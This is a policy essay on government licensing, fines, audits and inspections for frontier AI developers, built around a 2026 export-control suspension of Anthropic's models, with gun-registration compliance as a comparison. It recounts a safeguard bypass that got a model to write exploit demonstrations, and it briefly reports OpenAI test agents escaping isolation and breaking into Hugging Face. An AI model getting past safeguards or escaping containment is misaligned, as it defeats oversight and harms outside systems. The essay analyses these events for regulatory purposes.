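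Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, uses these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a license for a particular export. Agencies usually have to publish a draft of a new rule and take comments. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that an "is informed" letter skips this step and takes effect at once.

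Commerce has often sent these letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned specific buyers, but Anthropic's covered every foreign national. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using that rule to impose a worldwide license requirement.

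### When using a model might be an export

American law can treat a conversation inside the United States as an export. If a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as sending the design to India. This is called a "deemed export", and it occurs only if there is a *release* of technology or source code to the foreign person.

Answering a user's question probably doesn't release a model in this sense. The user sees the answer but never the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security said that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. Mayer Brown adds that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that using software on a remote server isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a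 bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law covered it.

Commerce could reply in two ways. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they help someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't mention any type of answer. Commerce could also argue that foreign laboratories can distill a model from its answers, so access amounts to release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. In any case, distillation better justifies cutting off customers who send millions of queries than banning every foreigner who asks a few questions a day.

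On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the company invoked the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great national importance. The Supreme Court had relied on the doctrine in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, before any judge had settled the case.

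### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic shut down both models for all users that night because it couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, since a Canadian working in Seattle on a temporary visa is also a foreign person. Anthropic couldn't have checked the passports of Fable's hundreds of millions of users in one evening.

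The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that restricting staff access might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. American employees could still legally use both models inside the company, so an export rule does not address the dangers of internal use.

### The dispute over the danger

The government's case comes mostly from what officials said afterward. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks also said the flaw gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the government's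 thinking, who complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a second reason, a fear that Mythos had already become available to China. This reason fits a ban on foreign users better than the first, since an American criminal can get around safeguards as easily as a foreign one.

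Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

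Later tests further supported this argument. In one case, Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If so, the shutdown took very little away from attackers, because they could still use the other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government could easily have checked it. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

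Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026), and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic.

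Some people outside the government also saw a case for acting. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi called the affair "about as stupid as it could have been" and denied that there had been a real jailbreak, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down. Christakis wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern or might be a disproportionate response.

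A short pause was defensible because, on June 12, officials couldn't be sure how far the bypass would go, and the model behind Fable's filters was better at hacking than almost any human. A few days would have been enough to repeat Amazon's test on Fable and its competitors. Nothing made public so far justifies keeping Fable offline for 18 days.

### Approval by negotiation

On June 26 Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable stayed under the controls for four more days.

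Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, set up teams for joint research, and provide computing power for government tests. These promises resemble license conditions, but no published rule required them, so a competitor couldn't tell whether officials would expect the same from it.

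OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days later than planned.

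OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market. When asked at the July hearing how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Officials had stopped one company within hours and held back another by asking. Both companies were easy to find and kept their weights private, so cutting off access was enough.

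### A secret framework and a public accord

On August 4 the White House showed AI companies the review framework that the June order had called for, but didn't plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

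The known details of the framework come from people close to the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but that officials hadn't clearly defined either term. During a review of up to 30 days, a company would keep the model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access. This would restrict internal use for a few weeks, which neither the June letter nor the request to OpenAI did. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose developers would avoid the review but worry that customers will prefer government-approved products.

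Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how a voluntary framework can become compulsory in practice. The test is classified, so a company has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. A company that stays away may also lose valuable customers, because the government helps choose the early users. Reddy considers the possibility that companies will ignore the framework if nobody forces them to take part, but thinks this is unlikely after June.

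On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the president that contained four public safety commitments but no dates. The administration's AI task force and the six companies met on December 3 and agreed on a schedule. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, by December 31 each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

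The auditor deadline is a small step forward, because it gives the public a date on which to ask each company who its auditor is. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and still have no audit a year later. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord carries no penalties. New York can fine a large developer that misses the state's registration deadline, which falls one day after the accord's.

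### The objection to unchecked power

Commerce didn't need other departments' approval to impose the June controls. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler confirmed that they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. This made it easier to block a model than to license it. Anthropic had no hearing and no published criteria to meet. In a June 18 letter, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked Lutnick what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when access could return (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

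The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the broadest objection, arguing that the president took control of frontier releases without clear authority from Congress and that the secrecy invites abuse. For example, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Under the present arrangement, outsiders might never find out about such decisions. The think tank doesn't claim that either has happened, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

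It is reasonable to suspect that officials held a grudge against Anthropic, because in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on how the military could use its models. But OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, also had to hold back its new model, which suggests that officials were genuinely worried about hacking. They still treated the companies differently, since OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received a worldwide ban.

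The criticism also comes from the right. R Street, a free-market think tank, asked whether the government can now use a kill switch on any AI laboratory whenever somebody reports a flaw. It later joined the Center for American Progress and 26 other groups in a September letter, published by ARI (2026), urging the president to release the framework. The groups accepted that some parts might have to stay secret for national security, but wanted the standards and the structure of the process made public.

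Hardly any of these critics say the government should lack the power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic itself wants officials to have that power, under a law with a fair and transparent process. Bills in Congress, including the MONITOR Act, would establish such a process. Rasser proposes a review agency that could check an urgent claim within 72 hours and impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow bypass might require only a patch and closer monitoring. The June dispute ended with much the same remedy, after the models had been unavailable for 18 days.

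Such an agency would have to be independent enough to contradict the White House. Rasser would build it around CAISI, which had only about 30 staff in July, and would protect its funding and give its leaders fixed terms. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI center were informally answering to a White House office, which makes those protections more urgent.

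## Keeping known companies from cutting corners

The case for licensing is strongest for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because officials know where to find them and can question, fine or stop them, as the June shutdown of Fable showed. But a licensed company can still skip a test that would delay a profitable launch if it thinks nobody will notice or the fine will be small.

### When a fine is large enough

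In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a calculation, and the same calculation fits a company that cares only about money. It obeys a rule when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by 30 days, and the model would add $10 million a day to the company's profit. Skipping the test would gain the company $300 million. For companies that skip the test to lose money on average, the penalty has to exceed $600 million if officials catch half of such violations, or $6 billion if they catch one in 20.

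A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum penalties with that revenue, with daily fines added up over a full year. The last column gives the chance of detection at which the expected penalty would equal the $300 million gain.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time the company needs to earn it | Chance of detection needed |
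|---|---|---|---|
| New York, not registering | $365,000 a year | 4 minutes | Never enough |
| New York (first violation) and California, safety duties | $1 million | 10 minutes | Never enough |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes | Never enough |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), not registering | $3.65 million a year | 38 minutes | Never enough |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), most other duties | $365 million a year | 2.7 days | 82 percent |
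| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion (3 percent of revenue) | 11 days | 20 percent |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), defying an emergency order | $3.65 billion a year | 27 days | Doesn't apply to a skipped test |
| An 18-day halt of all sales | $2.5 billion in lost revenue | 18 days | 12 percent, or more if the halt also cuts costs |

The small fine for not registering, $1,000 a day, should be enough for famous companies because they gain almost nothing by refusing. Filing takes a few hours, and officials would notice at once if OpenAI were missing from the list. The New York State Senate's text of section 1428 also lets the state collect any unpaid fees, so a company can't save money by not registering.

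The fines for breaking the safety duties are much too small. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lists what the attorney general can sue a large developer for: a missing or defective document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow its own safety framework. The legislature cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even $10 million would have been less than two hours' revenue for the company in the table. An older New York law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that persistently breaks the law, and a company would probably fear that more than the fine.

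The FRONTIER Act's largest penalty, $10 million a day, applies only to defying an emergency order, as *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office confirms. For most other breaches, the U.S. House of Representatives text caps the penalty at $1 million a day. The company in the example could launch on time, finish the test 30 days late and owe at most $30 million, which would leave it $270 million ahead.

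Defying an emergency order could also cost a company less than obeying it if the fine were the only penalty. A company that got all its revenue from the suspended model would lose $137 million a day by obeying, while the fine for refusing is $10 million a day. But willful defiance can bring up to 10 years in prison, which is a much better deterrent for the people who make the decision.

The July text has another gap. When a verification organization recommends safety improvements, a "very large" developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. If the verifier considers it inadequate, the text sets no fine for leaving the problem unfixed, unless the developer has also misled officials or broken its own framework. ARI complained in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal required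 a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The binding standards in the SAFE AI draft, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three main federal bills, would fill that gap.

Fixed fines also hurt smaller companies more. A $1 million fine is 10 minutes of revenue for the company in the table but about 15 hours for one with $600 million a year. Congress should follow the European Union and set the maximum fine as a share of revenue. The EU uses a maximum of €15 million when that is higher, which covers a laboratory with no sales but would do little to deter one with billions of dollars from investors. For that kind of laboratory, a share of yearly AI spending would work better.

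Licensing adds a much larger threat, because officials can revoke a company's license. But they would hesitate to cut off hospitals and government offices that use the company's models over a late test report, and the company would know that. For this reason, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended a "pyramid" of penalties in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), starting with warnings and ending with the loss of a license. Officials are more likely to impose a penalty that fits the offense, and companies are more likely to believe they will.

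### Promises that companies have changed

Anthropic's record shows how strong the temptation to cut corners can be. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy said that Anthropic wouldn't train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Anthropic removed that language on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company also turned its commitment to protect model weights from theft by the most capable governments into a recommendation for the whole industry.

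Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals. The policy containing the old promise had always included an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without similar protections.

The main reason for the change was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a good argument for licensing, because if a company would fall behind by taking precautions that its rivals skip, a license can require the same precautions of all of them, at least within one country.

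Anthropic (2026) gives another reason, which is more awkward for regulators. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

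This kind of doubt lets a company choose the convenient answer. Anthropic acknowledged that under its old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. A license that imposed stricter conditions above a capability threshold would create the same incentive. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

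thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to think that an honest change was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

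ARI says that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later, explaining that the early release was experimental.

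Voluntary frameworks have still had some effect. To meet its own policy, Anthropic built filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Within months of the policy's first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic. The frameworks seem to work best when a safeguard is affordable and worst when it would make a company fall behind its competitors.

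New York's law wouldn't have prevented the February change, because it fines a company for breaking its framework but not for openly weakening it. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. It also publishes a separate framework to meet its legal duties. The law favors companies that promise little, because a company that promises more risks a fine for falling short. Minimum standards from a regulator would remove that advantage.

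By November the worry had spread inside the companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

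Anonymous fears don't prove that anyone has cut corners, and Anthropic's delay is evidence of caution. But outsiders can't check either account, because the models are internal. Some employees have suggested that companies keep their strongest models to themselves and offer outsiders only limited services built on them. If companies did this, a license that applied only to releases would miss even more of their models.

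### Whether a license would have prevented the July break-in

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin supported the bill by pointing out that OpenAI's test agents escaped in July and broke into Hugging Face.

Registration wouldn't have prevented the escape, since officials already knew who OpenAI was. A license might have helped if it covered internal testing and set conditions for dangerous experiments. It could have required OpenAI to have an outsider check the isolation of the test computers before switching off the model's safeguards. This check would take little effort, and an outsider who tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment might have found the weakness. But OpenAI's own engineers thought the agents were isolated, and an inspector who only read their plans would probably have agreed.

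The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have had some chance of catching the problem, because the July text makes their assessments cover internal use and requires a report at least every six months. But a verifier might never have looked at that particular test. The escape wouldn't have brought a fine unless OpenAI had broken its own framework or failed to report it.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in response to the break-in. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, which no law then required. This wouldn't prevent an escape, but it could shorten one, as long as the agents hadn't copied themselves to computers outside the developer's control. Compliance is also easy to check, because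 an inspector can ask the company to demonstrate a shutdown.

### What inspections can change

The best evidence that inspections make companies safer comes from ordinary workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected by California's workplace-safety agency with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The agency had picked the inspected workplaces at random from dangerous industries, so they weren't simply the ones with the best or worst managers.

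Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4 percent compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

Fines after such inspections are usually small, so Becker's calculation probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. An inspector can also point out a hazard that managers had overlooked or kept postponing. Inspections may help at AI companies in the same way, since a safety team there may know about a weakness for months but lack the authority to delay a launch. A written finding from an inspector would make the team's case much harder for managers to ignore.

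Workplace inspections are only a partial guide to inspecting frontier AI developers. Inspectors in a workplace can look for known hazards, such as a missing machine guard, but nobody fully knows what makes a frontier model safe. Injuries at work are also common enough that researchers could measure the effect of inspections. There are about ten frontier developers and disasters are very rare, so an AI regulator might never learn how much its inspections had helped.

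The evidence therefore best supports inspecting ordinary precautions. An inspector can check who can copy a model's weights, whether test computers can reach the internet, and whether the company ran its promised tests before staff began using the model. Officials should choose some of these checks at random and give little warning, because a company that knows the date and subject of an inspection can fix or hide lapses beforehand.

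### Who chooses the auditor

An outside auditor can do much of this work, but only if willing to report bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution.

The researchers changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned an auditor to each of those plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

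Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited then polluted less, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors and how much from checking their work. An AI audit also depends more on judgment than a pollution reading does, which makes a false report harder to prove and, if anything, gives an AI auditor more freedom to please a client.

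The FRONTIER Act's July text includes part of Gujarat's remedy. In the yearly audits of large developers, the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. A verification organization must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes first. The under secretary of commerce can also order another assessment to check the findings. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, welcomes a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office of whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry.

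But the developer still chooses the auditor or verifier. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries that they caused by willful misconduct. Victims therefore couldn't sue a verifier that was merely careless, though it could lose its license. The White House accord has the same basic weakness as the old system in Gujarat because, as Stan reports, the six companies will hire their own outside auditors.

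The Gujarat results are a strong reason for Congress to have the under secretary assign the verifiers. Random assignment will work less well if only two or three firms are qualified, because each will expect to meet the same clients again. ARI says that an independent private market for this work doesn't exist yet, and wants the government to do the checking until one does. Starting with the government is sensible because Congress can give work to private verifiers later, but would struggle to replace bad ones once the whole industry depended on them.

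### When a company certifies its own product

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator leaves too much of the checking to the company. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it wrong readings.

Airlines could not fly the Boeing 737 MAX until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it, so the plane was licensed. But American law let the FAA delegate much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. About 1,500 people worked in this delegation program, and the FAA office that oversaw them had only a few dozen staff.

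During development, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The safety assessment that Boeing gave the FAA didn't reflect the change, and key officials didn't understand how the final version worked. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

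Those employees had reasons to stay quiet. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model, and 39 percent of the representatives who answered a 2016 company survey said they had felt undue pressure. Delegation can work, since the FAA has used it for decades in an industry with an excellent safety record. It failed here because the regulator no longer understood the part of the design that mattered, and the employees representing it depended on Boeing for their careers.

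AI regulators could easily end up in the same position. A model's abilities can change between its assessment and its release, just as MCAS changed, and the developer will always know more than the regulator. The FRONTIER Act handles part of this problem well by requiring a verifier to send a new report within seven days if it determines that a change in the model has invalidated its earlier approval. That helps only if the verifier learns about the change, so developers should have to report it.

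### Employees who report problems

Employees often know about a skipped test long before an inspector does, so their reports are the cheapest way for a regulator to raise the chance of detection. Axios found more than two dozen people willing to talk about the dangers of unreleased models, and talking to a regulator should be at least as easy as talking to a reporter.

Companies can discourage employees from speaking out. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. An engineer with several million dollars in shares therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

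California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic risks. It also protects employees who give such warnings, but only if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A programmer on another team who noticed a false safety report would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The FRONTIER Act's July text is weaker. It lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it doesn't forbid companies from punishing employees who do. The under secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review those from the public, so an engineer's warning could go unread. Congress should protect all employees and contractors from retaliation and require officials to read their reports.

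It could also pay whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when a case brings in more than $1 million. Ten percent of New York's maximum fine for a first violation would be $100,000, which is little for someone who may never work in the industry again. If a company with $50 billion in revenue were fined 3 percent of that revenue, the same share would be $150 million. Rewards that large could attract some false accusations, but officials can investigate before paying.

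### Whether reputation and lawsuits are enough

Companies already have strong reasons to avoid a disaster. Boeing's criminal penalty for deceiving the FAA about MCAS was $243.6 million, while the grounding of the 737 MAX cost it more than $20 billion. An AI company whose model caused a massacre would lose customers, staff and investors, and perhaps its independence. On this view, a government fine adds very little deterrence, and a license mostly adds delay.

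Reputation probably prevents a lot of carelessness that customers can see, but it can't do much about an unreleased model that nobody outside the company knows about. Boeing had all these reasons to be careful before the first crash, but its managers seem to have thought that a disaster was unlikely and the cost of delay was certain. A huge future loss may influence an overconfident company less than an inspector who can stop its work today.

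A catastrophe can also cost far more than a company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can spend $8 billion on a safeguard that removes a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The safeguard saves society $100 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than its $500 billion, so the safeguard saves the company only $5 billion on average, and skipping it is more profitable. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and making lawsuits easier to win doesn't solve it.

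Lawsuits are more useful for smaller harms, such as a break-in that costs a hospital $50 million. New York's act gives victims no new right to sue, and developers can still argue that someone else was responsible. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft by a House Democrat that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. Insurers would then have a reason to check a developer's precautions before covering it and to charge careless companies more.

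Stronger liability would be a good addition to a license but a poor replacement for one. Unlike a license, it can also apply to a developer the regulator had never heard of, because a victim can still sue.

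## Finding those who do not register: evidence from gun laws

Inspections, audits and fines work only on developers that officials know about, and no AI register has existed long enough to show how many would avoid registering. Gun laws offer the most evidence, because several governments have ordered owners to register weapons that many of them wanted to keep private.

### How many gun owners registered

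The compliance rate is the number of registered weapons divided by the number that should be registered. Police can count the registered weapons, but the number that should be registered is usually a guess because the government has no other record of who owns weapons.

Connecticut passed its law in April 2013, four months after the massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The law banned the sale of semi-automatic guns with military-style features, including the popular AR-15 rifle, but owners could keep the ones they had if they registered them by the end of the year. State police received 50,242 applications, according to BuzzFeed's *There are more than 50,000 assault weapons in Connecticut*.

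*Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons* (Haar, 2014) explains two estimates of the total, both from the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association. The lower one starts with 460,000 background checks on residents buying rifles since 1998. About a quarter of rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, which gives 115,000. The higher one uses national sales and manufacturing figures to estimate that the state had 1.2 million rifles, of which 372,000 took large magazines. By these estimates, owners registered between 14 and 44 percent. The estimates may be too high, because the association doesn't believe such a law can work and some owners had sold their rifles or moved them out of state. But the lower one also leaves out private sales and every banned model except the AR-15, so most of the weapons probably went unregistered.

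New York passed a similar law in January 2013. The Trace's *Why the low turnout for New York's assault weapons registry* (2015) reports that 23,847 owners registered 44,485 weapons, while the same trade association thought New Yorkers might own a million. If so, about 4 percent of the weapons were registered. In CityLand's *Assault Rifles and The Impact of New York State’s SAFE Act* (2018), James Jacobs, a law professor at New York University, estimated that "perhaps 10 percent" of owners had registered, but he didn't explain the figure.

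The estimated share of Illinois owners who registered their banned weapons depends almost entirely on how many such owners there are assumed to be. The Washington Examiner's *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline* reports that 29,357 people had registered 68,992 weapons by the deadline of January 1, 2024. The 1.2 percent is their share of all 2.4 million people who hold a state firearm owner's card, many of whom own no banned weapon. WBEZ's *Illinois assault weapon registrations by the numbers* (2024) cites a national poll in which 20 percent of gun owners said they had an AR-15. If that were true of Illinois cardholders, 480,000 people should have registered, and about 6 percent of them did. But WBEZ also reports that gun advocates and experts put the number of affected owners in the tens of thousands. If there were 90,000, about a third had registered.

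Canada required owners to register every rifle and shotgun by January 2003. By November 2006 they had registered 7.1 million guns. Mauser (2007), in *Hubris in the North*, found estimates of the total ranging from the government's preferred 7.7 million to more than 25 million. By the government's estimate, 92 percent of guns were registered, while Mauser, a critic of the registry, thought about half were. Much of the disagreement is about surveys, because some owners won't tell a telephone interviewer that they have a gun. According to openparliament.ca, a later minister accused the previous government of lowering its estimate of the total to make compliance look better.

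After the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons and paid owners to hand them in, through a buy-back rather than a register. Police had estimated that there were between 50,000 and 240,000 banned guns, according to an opposition party statement carried by Scoop. Owners handed in or modified 61,332 guns and parts. In *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*, the Office of the Auditor-General declined to judge compliance because the estimates were so uncertain.

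New Zealand then opened a register of all lawful guns in June 2023. Every lawful owner already needed a license, so police knew how many people had to sign up. New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) reports that 138,115 of 219,955 license holders had signed up after three years, with two years left before the deadline.

| Law | Registered or handed in | Estimated total | Share | Basis of the total |
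|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 2013 | 50,242 applications | 115,000 to 372,000 weapons | 14 to 44% | Industry estimates from background checks and sales |
| New York, 2013–14 | 44,485 weapons | Up to 1 million weapons | 4% or more | Industry estimate |
| Illinois, 2023 | 29,357 people | 90,000 to 480,000 people | 6 to 33% | Experts' rough guesses and a national poll |
| Canada, by 2006 | 7.1 million guns | 7.7 to 25 million guns | 28 to 92% | Mostly surveys |
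| New Zealand buy-back, 2019 | 61,332 guns and parts | 50,000 to 240,000 guns | 26% to nearly all | Police estimates |
| New Zealand register, June 2026 | 138,115 people | 219,955 people | 63% so far | Count of licenses |

### Why owners stayed away

Illinois gun owners risked little by ignoring the law. WBEZ counted more than 80 sheriffs who said they wouldn't enforce or comply with it. Even the Cook County sheriff, who supported the law, said officers could find an unregistered weapon only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime.

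Registering a gun felt risky. In New York, critics saw registration as the first step toward confiscation. A gun dealer pointed out in WBEZ's *Assault style weapons in Illinois legally need to be registered by owners* (2024) that an Illinois owner who missed the registration deadline could come forward only by admitting to having an illegal weapon. Some owners didn't know that the law covered their guns, and the state adopted its final rules about two weeks after the deadline.

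New Zealand made registration much easier. Owners have up to five years to register and pay no fee, but must register sooner if they do something like buy another gun, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Firearms licence holders are required to register starting June 24*. Canada's former firearms commissioner told Parliament that Canada had dropped its fees and accepted late registrations with "no questions asked" (openparliament.ca).

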